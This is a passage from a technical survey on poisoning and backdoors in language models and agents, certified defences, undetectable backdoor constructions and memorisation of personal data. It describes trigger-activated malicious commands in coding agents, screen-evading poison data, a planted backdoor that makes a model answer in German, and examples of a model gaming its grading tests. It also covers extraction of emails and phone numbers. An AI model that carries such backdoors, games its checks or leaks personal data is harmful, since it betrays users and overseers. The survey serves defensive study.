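The backdoor's successes were concentrated in a small group of requests. If every response to the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, about 44% of requests would produce it at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

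Without the trigger, the agents behaved normally. They never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of responses on versions of the attack tests without the trigger. Their scores on ordinary benchmarks were within a point of those of unpoisoned models, so the usual tests would give a developer no reason to suspect an attack.

However, these results required far more than 250 documents, since a poison rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents here. Hu and colleagues also made five training runs with only 250, covering all three model sizes, and none of the resulting agents produced the command. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare string on 1.4% of requests, counting 32 attempts each, but this was a single run. The kind of poison also mattered, as a second style of poisoned text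 at the same 0.1% rate reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger in the largest model. So 250 documents are enough for one simple behaviour, but more complicated behaviours can require many more or may not survive later training.

Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text and poison, and the larger models were more vulnerable on average, so the small size of the models offers little reassurance. Results varied a lot between runs (from 24% to 84% for the middle size with the ordinary trigger), and nobody knows whether the trend continues to models hundreds of times larger. The planted behaviour was also one fixed command, and it is an open question whether poisoned web text could make a coding agent insert subtle flaws suited to each program it edits.

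### The price of a certificate

When models trained on separate parts of the data vote on a token, each poisoned document can change one vote and so reduce the winning token's lead by two. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents therefore requires a lead of at least 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models even if they all agree. Dividing 260 billion training tokens among 500 models gives each one 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, a 500th of the size of the original model.

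Training all 500 small models would take about a 500th of the computation needed to train the single large one, because training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Running them all would take about as much computation as running the large model, because together they have 13 billion parameters. The drawback is lower quality. Each small model would be 23 times smaller than the smallest model in the 2025 experiments, and a vote among weak models can't be expected to recover what one large model learns from all the data.

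The models also can't be expected to vote unanimously. If 60% vote for the winning token and 20% for the runner-up, a lead of 500 votes requires 1,250 models trained on 208 million tokens each, and such small models would probably agree even less. The lead would have to be that large for every token of an answer. Certifying only that the vote can't produce one particular harmful token still requires at least 500 models, because 250 captured models would be a majority of any smaller group and could force any token.

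To keep the quality of the 13-billion-parameter model, the developer would need 500 separate datasets of 260 billion tokens each, or 130 trillion tokens in total, far more text than all the world's books contain. The 500 voters in Ghitu and Wicker's test avoided this requirement only because they were fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model.

Differential privacy has a similar problem. Limiting the effect of 250 documents to a factor of about 2.7 through group privacy would require an ε of 0.004 per document, far below the values common in deep learning.

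A vote among far fewer models would probably stop the gibberish attack, but the certificate wouldn't cover 250 poisoned documents. Suppose ten models get 26 billion tokens each. If the 250 documents are spread evenly, each model sees about 25, and even 100 weren't enough in the experiments. An attacker who could direct documents to particular models would have to backdoor six of the ten for a majority, which would take roughly 600 to 1,500 documents. But the certificate for ten models covers at most five documents, because it must hold even if a single document can backdoor a model. Nobody has seen such potent poison in pretraining or proved that it can't exist.

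### Does a near-constant dose fit the Lethal Dose Conjecture?

Wang and colleagues conjecture a limit of about N/n poisoned examples, which grows with the dataset size, N, but the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed did not. The two findings are compatible because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence, and ordinary training isn't designed as a defence.

Suppose that 6 billion tokens, the smallest dataset in the experiments, are enough to learn how to continue a text sensibly after an unfamiliar phrase. The dataset of 260 billion tokens is 43 times as large, so the best defence could withstand about 43 times as much poison on it. Ordinary training gained no measurable robustness from the extra data. A larger dataset therefore helps a defender withstand more poison only if the training method makes use of the extra data, for example by splitting it among several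 models and combining their outputs by vote.

If a model needs all 260 billion tokens to acquire an ability, N/n is close to 1 for that ability, as it is on ImageNet. The conjecture then implies that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples could defeat any defence. Developers presumably train on so much text to get these abilities.

The experiments don't test the conjecture, which is about the best possible attack. If one attack fails with 100 documents, a better one might still succeed. The conjecture is also already doubtful when the right answer is as noisy as it is in natural text, where many next words are acceptable.

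### Filters and dilution

Developers already screen training data, and a filter that catches most poisoned documents forces an attacker to submit more of them. If it removes 99% of them at random, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to submit about 25,000. False alarms limit how strict the filter can be. A training set of 260 billion tokens holds about 155 million documents, if they are as long as the average poisoned one. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000 of them. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, reviewers would find one for every 620 false alarms.

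The larger problem is that a 99% catch rate applies only to the poison used to test the filter and guarantees nothing about new poison. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude look for training data that could get past a screen like those Anthropic uses in production and still misalign a small research model. Claude could test its data against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The screen is only one of several defences, however, and the test deliberately favoured the attacker.

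Adding clean data to dilute the poison can even backfire. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model had written under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A model trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, written for other users without the instruction, answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of responses.

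Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so training has no way to tell which of them goes with German, and it favours the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the name. In the regression model, the share of the planted behaviour that the trigger brings out is

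L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, L rises from 3% without clean data to 76% with 100,000 clean examples. If q = 0, clean data have no effect. The formula doesn't account for the result with a second model, Gemma, which learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data.

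The effect also occurs with more worrying behaviour. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the tests that graded its work after a prompt asked it to. After training on 970 such examples, at most 6.7% of the model's responses to unrelated questions under the same prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. Replacing 80% of the examples with clean answers to similar tasks raised the figure to 15.7%, while replacing the same share with mathematics problems gave 6.0%.

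A developer who checks each dataset separately, by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour, could therefore approve two datasets that together produce a backdoor. These results don't show that clean data usually makes poisoning worse. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of human preference data failed to produce a general backdoor, and in their own experiments, adding clean data eventually weakened the effect once poisoned examples became very rare. They tested only fine-tuning of small language models and a small image classifier, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining. But any guarantee based on dilution would require proof that more clean data never helps the attacker, and these experiments are counterexamples to that claim.

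### What control of the sources can promise

An attacker still has to get the documents into the dataset. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That is nearly three times the share that Hu and colleagues used, and about 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data in the 2025 experiments.

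Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. This reduces opportunities for attack but guarantees nothing about the resulting model. Source control is more useful when combined with a certificate, because every certificate depends on an assumption about how much of the data the attacker controls. For instance, if the developer accepts at most ten documents from each verified contributor, an attacker needs 25 contributors to place 250 documents.

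The developer could also split the data by source, so that all text from one website or contributor trains the same voting model. The certificate then covers a given number of poisoned sources instead of poisoned documents. Against an attacker who controls 25 sources, 50 unanimous models would be enough, each trained on 5.2 billion tokens, ten times as many as in the split by document. Someone who filled Wikipedia with poison would control only one vote. But the guarantee fails if the attacker secretly owns 26 sources, and registering websites is cheap, so it depends on how well the developer checks who controls each source.

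Developers can also limit what an agent can do, regardless of what its model has learned. Hu and colleagues suggest isolating agents from the rest of the computer, giving them as few permissions as possible and asking a person to confirm risky commands. If a separate program blocks every command that isn't on a fixed list, a planted command outside the list won't run, however many poisoned documents the attacker placed in the training data. The list can't stop an agent from misusing a permitted command or writing flawed code, and a shorter list makes the agent less useful.

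## Backdoors that cannot be detected but can sometimes be removed

The attackers considered so far could only supply data, while the developer ran the training honestly. An organisation that pays another company to train its model cannot be sure that the training is honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions.

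"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on applications that it kept out of the training data. But the company can use a secret key to change a few insignificant details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

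A backdoor is undetectable here if every polynomial-time test gives practically the same results on backdoored models as on honestly trained ones. A test with unlimited time, or one that breaks the underlying cryptography, might still detect it.

### Observers who can only query the model

The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one.

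The trainer adds a signature check to a finished classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that a particular bit of the message specifies. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer. With a signature of 2,048 bits, activating the backdoor changes at most 2,049 bits of the input. A photograph has room for this, but a form with a few short fields is too small to hold the signature.

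An observer who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. The construction therefore assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. An observer who reads the weights may recognise the signature check, but still can't find an input that triggers it. Even someone who has seen many backdoored inputs can't make a new one.

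Further training may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that its gradient is exactly zero for every loss function and gradient descent never changes it. (A gradient of exactly zero would look suspicious to anyone who checked.)

### Observers who can read the weights

The second construction withstands an observer who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models. In a random Fourier feature model, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. For an input x, feature i is

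cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a random Gaussian vector, bᵢ is a random shift and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries. Training only chooses how much weight each feature gets in a final sum, and the sign of that sum is the classification.

The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm faithfully on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. The trainer picks a secret vector k and chooses the gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign whatever weights training produced, and the classification flips.

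To detect this, a test would have to distinguish ordinary Gaussian vectors from ones that cluster at regular intervals along a single unknown direction. This is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. Earlier work showed that it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The assumption is that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for quantum computers to solve in polynomial time for arbitrary lattices. One is to estimate the length of the shortest vector between grid points, and the other is to find a full set of independent vectors that are nearly as short as possible.

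This backdoor is easier to copy than the first. Anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. The method also requires the first layer to stay random, whereas ordinary neural networks train all their layers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues built a similar backdoor for another simple type of network, based on a different hardness assumption, but left open whether either backdoor would survive further training.

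Later researchers have extended the result. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no test can find, however much computing power it uses, so a breakthrough in cryptanalysis wouldn't expose them. It also discusses a 2024 extension to language models, which relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still far from practical. The original construction is simple enough that *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether it can be built with ordinary numerical software.

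The lattice results that Anthropic published in November 2026 don't undermine the 2022 theorem. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the new quantum algorithm attacks certain problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. The backdoor relies on the hardness of problems on arbitrary lattices. A break there would have helped defenders, but Anthropic reported no better attack. Other results in the same release strengthen the case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices. The signature backdoor is even less exposed to lattice attacks, because it can use any one-way function, including ones unrelated to lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based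 cryptography.

### A malicious trainer and a malicious data source

An attacker who can only submit training data can't use either construction, because one requires editing the network and the other requires choosing its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more general limit. Suppose a rule determines which inputs trigger the backdoor, and this rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the trained model responds correctly to new triggers, the training algorithm must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers could learn it by running the same algorithm. The attacker therefore can't install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

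Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's backdoored models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance on new lists under this rule, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

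However, the defender needs representative examples of triggers. Kaneko also tested a defender who had only the backdoored model and used an existing search method to propose likely triggers. When a trigger consisted of three to eight strings that all had to appear in the text, this defender needed about three times as many examples as a defender with correct labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

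Poisoned data can produce backdoors that nobody finds in practice. Hu and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in agents that scored normally on ordinary benchmarks. But the developer has the poisoned examples in the training set, whereas a trainer who tampers only with random numbers leaves nothing suspicious in the data.

The guarantees against poisoning don't hold against a malicious trainer, because voting certificates and differential privacy both assume that someone trustworthy runs the training algorithm. A client could demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but would also have to supply the random numbers or get a proof that the company drew them fairly. Producing such proofs takes considerably more computation than training. They are also much less useful if the client relies on the company to choose the algorithm.

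### Asking only random questions

A client who can't detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it. For example, the client can add different random noise to several copies of an input and average the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But an attacker who expects the noise can use a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen target.

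Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead query the model at points spread over the whole range of inputs. They use random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s for computing the answer to a particular question from the answers to random ones.

Suppose a model should compute f(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. It is right for 99% of inputs, but an attacker has made it answer 0 for the input (10, 20), where the correct answer is 29. The defender draws a random pair, say (70, 44), and adds it to the input to get (80, 64). The model gives 26 for (70, 44) and 55 for (80, 64), and the difference is 29, the correct answer. Each pair on its own is completely random, so it has only a 1% chance of being one that the attacker corrupted. The defender repeats this with new random pairs and takes the most common result. The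 model never receives (10, 20), so the trigger has no effect.

With ordinary real numbers, adding a random vector could produce an input outside the permitted range. For a model that should be linear, the defender therefore works along straight lines through the input x\*:

1. Draw a random point x from the permitted range.
2. Draw a second point x′ on the line from x\* through x, choosing its distance so that x′, taken alone, is also uniformly random.
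3. Query the model at both points, and extend the line through the two answers back to x\*.
4. Repeat with new points, and take the median of the results.

If the two points lie at distances r and r′ from x\*, the estimate in step 3 is

(r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′)

Suppose a trigger makes the model give x\* a score of 95 instead of 44. At distances 0.9 and 0.8 from x\*, the model gives scores of 62 and 60. The estimate is (0.9 · 60 − 0.8 · 62)/0.1 = 44, which matches the score without the trigger.

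Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the model had output 61.9 and 60.1, the estimate would have been 45.7, so errors of 0.1 would have become an error of 1.7. The problem gets worse with more dimensions, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its edge. With 100 inputs, half of the random points lie more than 99.3% of the way from x\* to the edge. The two points are therefore usually close together and far from x\*, which magnifies the errors further.

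### What the guarantees cover

In the table, n is the number of inputs, s is a security parameter and C is a constant. The chance of failure becomes negligible as s grows. The guarantees also require uniformly distributed inputs, over a convex region in the first two rows and over all n-bit strings in the third.

| Correct labels are close to | Accuracy the suspect model needs | Error after the defence | Queries |
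|---|---|---|---|
| a linear function | within δ/(20n) for 99% of inputs | at most δ for any chosen input | order s |
| a polynomial of degree d | within δ/(Cnd²)^d for all but a fraction 1/(20d) of inputs | at most δ for any chosen input | order ds |
| a Fourier-heavy function | average squared error of at most τ²/36 | average squared error slightly above the permitted level | polynomial in n, 1/τ and s |

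In the first two rows, the error is the distance from the linear function or polynomial, and the number of queries is per prediction. The defender needs no labelled data except to check the suspect model's accuracy beforehand. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

The accuracy requirements are severe. To guarantee an error of at most 1 for a linear function of 100 variables, the suspect model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on 99% of inputs. For a polynomial of degree 3, the constants in the proof require an accuracy of about one part in 10¹⁵. Some increase in the required accuracy with degree is unavoidable, at least under a slightly stricter definition of success, because two polynomials can be almost equal nearly everywhere and still differ by 1 at the centre of the region.

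If the noise in the correct labels is benign, a refined method for linear functions reduces the growth in error from order n to order n^0.9. Even with a million inputs, this is only a fourfold improvement, ignoring constants. More usefully, an attacker can then no longer push the average prediction for a chosen input up or down.

The third row concerns functions of n bits, each written as 1 or −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. A function is Fourier-heavy if every parity in its sum has a weight of at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are examples. The defender queries the suspect model to find the parities in the sum, then estimates their weights from trusted labelled data. Every sufficiently accurate model yields the same parities, so the attacker has practically no influence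 on the new model.

For decision trees on n bits whose depth is the logarithm of n, this approach takes polynomial time, while the known method for learning from random examples takes more than polynomial time. But for a tree of depth 6 on 64 bits, this approach works only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about seven inputs in a million.

These guarantees don't depend on how the backdoor got into the model, so they also cover backdoors from poisoned data. The defender doesn't need to see the weights, either. However, if a few unusual inputs really do have labels that don't fit the linear function, the defender's answers for them will still follow the function and so be wrong.

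### Why this does not extend to open-ended text

Text has no known equivalent of the line through x\*. The answer to a question about a particular contract would have to be worked out from the answers to random prompts, each of which reveals nothing about the contract on its own. Rephrasing the question isn't enough, because an attacker could make the backdoor respond to the subject instead of the wording. It is also unclear what distribution the random prompts should come from. Real prompts are far from uniformly distributed, and a language model's answers to random strings of characters would be of little use.

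Even with suitable prompts, the defender would have to combine differently worded answers, which is also the problem with voting on whole answers. Language models are also far less accurate than the theorems require.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that some structure is necessary. If the correct labels are arbitrary, knowing the labels of some inputs doesn't help to predict any others. A defender who uses k labelled examples and q queries to the suspect model could then do just as well with about 2(k + q) labelled examples and no suspect model, so removing a backdoor is no easier than training a new model. Text is not arbitrary, but nobody has found a structure in it that would make random self-reduction possible. They leave open whether broader classes of real data have such a structure, and whether a defender who can read the weights could do better.

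## Memorised personal data: why models keep it and what can be promised

Even if nobody tampers with a model, it can harm the people in its training data by memorising their details and revealing them to strangers. Some theorems imply that accurate models have to memorise part of their training data, but not that a useful model has to memorise anyone's home address. Protections against leaking personal data differ widely in how strong their guarantees are.

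### Why accuracy can require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of a label by comparing two training runs. For a training set S that contains an input x with label y,

memorisation = P[model trained on S answers y for x] − P[model trained on S without this example answers y for x]

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it saw the answer.

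Suppose a classifier learns to name birds from 10,000 photographs, and 1,000 species appear in only one photograph each. Of these species, 500 each make up one in 10,000 of all bird photographs, so users will send in more of them. The other 500 are so rare that practically nobody will photograph them again. Memorising the rarer species is useless, but a single photograph doesn't show which group its species belongs to. A learner that ignores all 1,000 will fail on the 500 more common ones, which make up 5% of future photographs. To avoid these errors, it has to memorise the 500 useless labels as well.

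Feldman proved that this happens whenever the frequencies of the groups in the data have a long tail, meaning that many rare groups together make up a substantial share:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is roughly the average frequency of a group that appears once in the training data. In Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 groups, and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that only guesses on these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

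This also explains part of the accuracy loss from differential privacy. If a model trained without an example would predict its label correctly 10% of the time, pure differential privacy with ε = 1 per example allows at most 27% when the model is trained with it. The model can still learn common groups from many examples, so it loses accuracy mainly on rare groups.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites experiments on images and text that support the theory, but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

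### Remembering the irrelevant parts too

A memorised label may be only one word, such as "puffin", but some tasks force a model to retain much of the training examples themselves. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) showed this in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*

In a simplified example, each medical record has 10,000 yes-or-no entries, and the training data contains one record for each of 1,000 rare diseases. Each disease fixes a different set of 500 entries, and the other 9,500 are set by coin flips. Two patients with the same disease agree on about 5,250 entries and two with different diseases on about 5,000, give or take 50. A learner can therefore usually diagnose a new patient by finding the most similar training record. But it can't tell from a single record which 500 entries matter, so it has to keep far more than 500, most of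 them irrelevant to the disease.

Brown and colleagues proved this for a version of the problem in which the shared entries are barely enough for a diagnosis. Every learner with nearly the best possible accuracy must retain a constant fraction of the information in the dataset, including irrelevant details. They also attacked simple classifiers trained on synthetic data for such a task and recovered, on average, over 97% of the bits of the once-seen examples.

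Additional examples from the same group reduce the need for memorisation. With five records of one disease, the learner can discard every entry on which the records differ. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) proved in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that for this kind of task, the irrelevant information a learner must retain falls from the order of d bits with one example per group to d/4ⁿ with n examples, where d is the number of entries. For d = 10,000 and n = 5, that is about 10 bits, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the groups are Gaussian clouds, the bound falls much more slowly, as d/n, which leaves 2,000 bits after five examples.

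### Do the theorems cover names and addresses?

The proofs assume that many groups appear only once or a few times. Brown and colleagues also assume that the groups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language. They believe weaker results would hold without it. Their theorem concerns the information a model contains, which an attacker may have no practical way to extract.

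The main question about a home address is whether memorising it improves accuracy on anything people care about. A private address and a shop's address look alike in training text, and other pages may repeat the shop's address, so training a model to predict all text well favours storing both. Feldman and colleagues note that the material researchers have extracted from ChatGPT includes personal addresses, which seem highly sensitive but not particularly relevant to modelling language.

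Unlike the learner in the theorems, a developer knows that addresses and phone numbers have recognisable formats, and can decide that the model needn't predict them. If the developer replaces them with placeholders before training, the model mainly loses the ability to complete them, so the theorems don't justify keeping them in the training data.

They are more relevant to rare facts in ordinary prose. A description of one patient's unusual illness may teach the model something useful about medicine but also identify the patient, and no simple pattern separates the useful part from the sensitive part.

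### How much fits into a model

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation through compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text using that model. The paper counts as memorisation the bits that the trained model saves compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language.

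To find the maximum, they trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (The figure depends on the set-up: *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels.)

If the higher figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny part of its data. But that part could still include a particular person's details. A random ten-digit phone number takes only 33 bits, so the model could in principle store more than 800 million of them.

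### Membership inference at scale

The average training example is hard to identify as training data. Morris and colleagues tested the simplest kind of membership inference, which classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is low. They fitted a formula for the attack's success rate to small models and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that the attack does no better than chance on models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as current language models are.

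In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stronger attack could still work by training over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their attack compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained with the text and some without it. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the attack rates a random training example as more likely to be training data than a random outside example. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

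When each model was trained for one pass over an amount of data in the usual proportion to its size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Repeating data made the attack more successful. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

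These averages hide large differences between examples. Among the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be training data for one model, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Yet Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the 713 in practice. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can thus detect that a model trained on a text even when the model is very unlikely to output it.

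Membership inference is also a weak way to establish what a company trained on, because 29% of the most confident guesses are wrong. In a talk described in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal likewise said that membership inference can supply evidence in copyright disputes but not definitive proof.

### What comes out

A study of the 2023 version of ChatGPT, cited by Feldman and colleagues, estimated that attackers could extract at least 0.85% of the model's training data. More recent work measures the extraction of personal data specifically.

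In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), Subramani, Ghate and Diab took 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile, a public dataset, and prompted models trained on that dataset with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model, Pythia-6.9B, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. The table shows the share for three model sizes.

| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | US phone numbers without country code |
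|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% |

The sample is small and the models are old, but few newer models have public training data to check against. The models completed area codes about five times as often as full phone numbers, and even partial answers like these can be revealing.

An attacker doesn't always need the original text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-J-6B, another older open model, a blank email header 5,000 times. On average, its replies contained 374 distinct email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The researchers counted only addresses found in that data, because a model asked for an address will nearly always produce something that looks like one.

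Commercial models also memorise long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting two entire books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it covers only 14 books across four commercial models and doesn't claim a general rate.

### Telling memory from prediction

A correct completion doesn't prove memorisation. An email address, for example, may combine a name and an employer that both appear in the prompt. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) mentions the objection that such cues inflate estimates of memorisation.

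Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a test that compares each text with N similar texts that the model can't have seen, such as encyclopedia entries written after its training. Each text's score is the probability that the model generates it. The test then computes

p = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

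With 999 unseen texts and a permitted false-positive rate of 1%, a text counts as memorised only if at most nine of them score at least as high. The guarantee depends on how well the unseen texts match the tested ones. A text that fails the test may still be memorised, because another prompt might bring it out.

The correction can be large. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 correctly generated the next ten tokens for 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also for 1.8% of comparable passages that were not in that data. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore probably good predictions rather than memorised text.

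The test can also detect memorisation that ordinary extraction would miss. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages, the threshold was as low as 10⁻²⁷ for one book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would then count as memorised, though it would be too unlikely to obtain by sampling in practice. Such low probabilities only partly protect personal data, because someone with the model's weights and a short list of possible phone numbers could compare the numbers' probabilities directly.

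### Promises that are exact

If a developer leaves a record out of the training data, the model can't learn anything from that record. This guarantee holds against every attack, but it covers only that copy, and a phone number in the record may also appear on other websites.

The developer also has to find the records. Subramani and colleagues built improved detectors, which flagged 1.28 million strings in the Pile as phone numbers without a country code. Judging by a sample they checked by hand, only about 280,000 were real, so removing everything flagged would delete about a million harmless strings. They didn't measure how many real numbers the detectors missed.

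Deletion after training can be exact too if the developer has prepared for it. SISA, a method from 2021, trains separate models on separate parts of the data, as voting defences do, and saves each model at intervals during training. When someone asks for a record's deletion, the developer takes the last version of the affected model saved before the record was used and retrains from there without the record. With 20 models, each trained in a single pass over its part and saved ten times, a deletion takes on average less than 3% of the computation used for the original training.

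After that, the record has no more influence than if it had never been in the dataset. This promise applies only from the deletion onward, and other copies of the record still influence the model. Like voting, the method lowers accuracy and, if the models are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, doesn't cover the pretraining data.

Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee than excluding sensitive data from training, but the guarantee covers every unit of data, so nobody has to find the sensitive ones. VaultGemma shows that developers can train a whole language model with differential privacy.

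### Promises with gaps

An output filter can guarantee that a service never prints a particular string, such as a phone number, but the model may still spell the number out in words or encode it. The filter also offers no protection once the weights are public. Its list of blocked strings is itself a collection of secrets, and if it blocks one phone number but not similar ones, an attacker can infer which is real.

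Removing duplicates from the training data reduces how much a model memorises, but gives no guarantee for any particular record. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with no repeated 64-token sequences. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed training texts correctly barely more often than unseen texts, so they could have produced nearly all the extracted text by prediction rather than memorisation. These models were small, and real data are harder to clean. If a person's address appears on 100 differently worded pages, removing duplicate pages leaves all 100 copies of the address.

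Approximate unlearning gives the weakest guarantee. The developer trains the finished model further to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists ways attackers have recovered supposedly forgotten information, including rephrasing questions, retraining the model briefly on related data, and even storing the weights with less precision. Unlearning can also damage unrelated knowledge, and Habernal warned that it may affect a model's safety.

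Ha and colleagues propose overwriting instead. Their method fine-tunes the model on about ten examples that link the person to an invented birthday or a non-existent address. In tests on seven models, it withstood a wide range of attacks, including some by attackers with access to the weights, but it comes with no proof. It also makes the model state falsehoods about real people, and the researchers acknowledge that others could misuse it to plant false information.

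Some remedy is clearly needed. When Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, it always gave a precise birthday and gave a consistent home address in 54% of cases. A consistent answer isn't necessarily correct, and public figures are much easier to learn about than private citizens.

### An argument for keeping private data out

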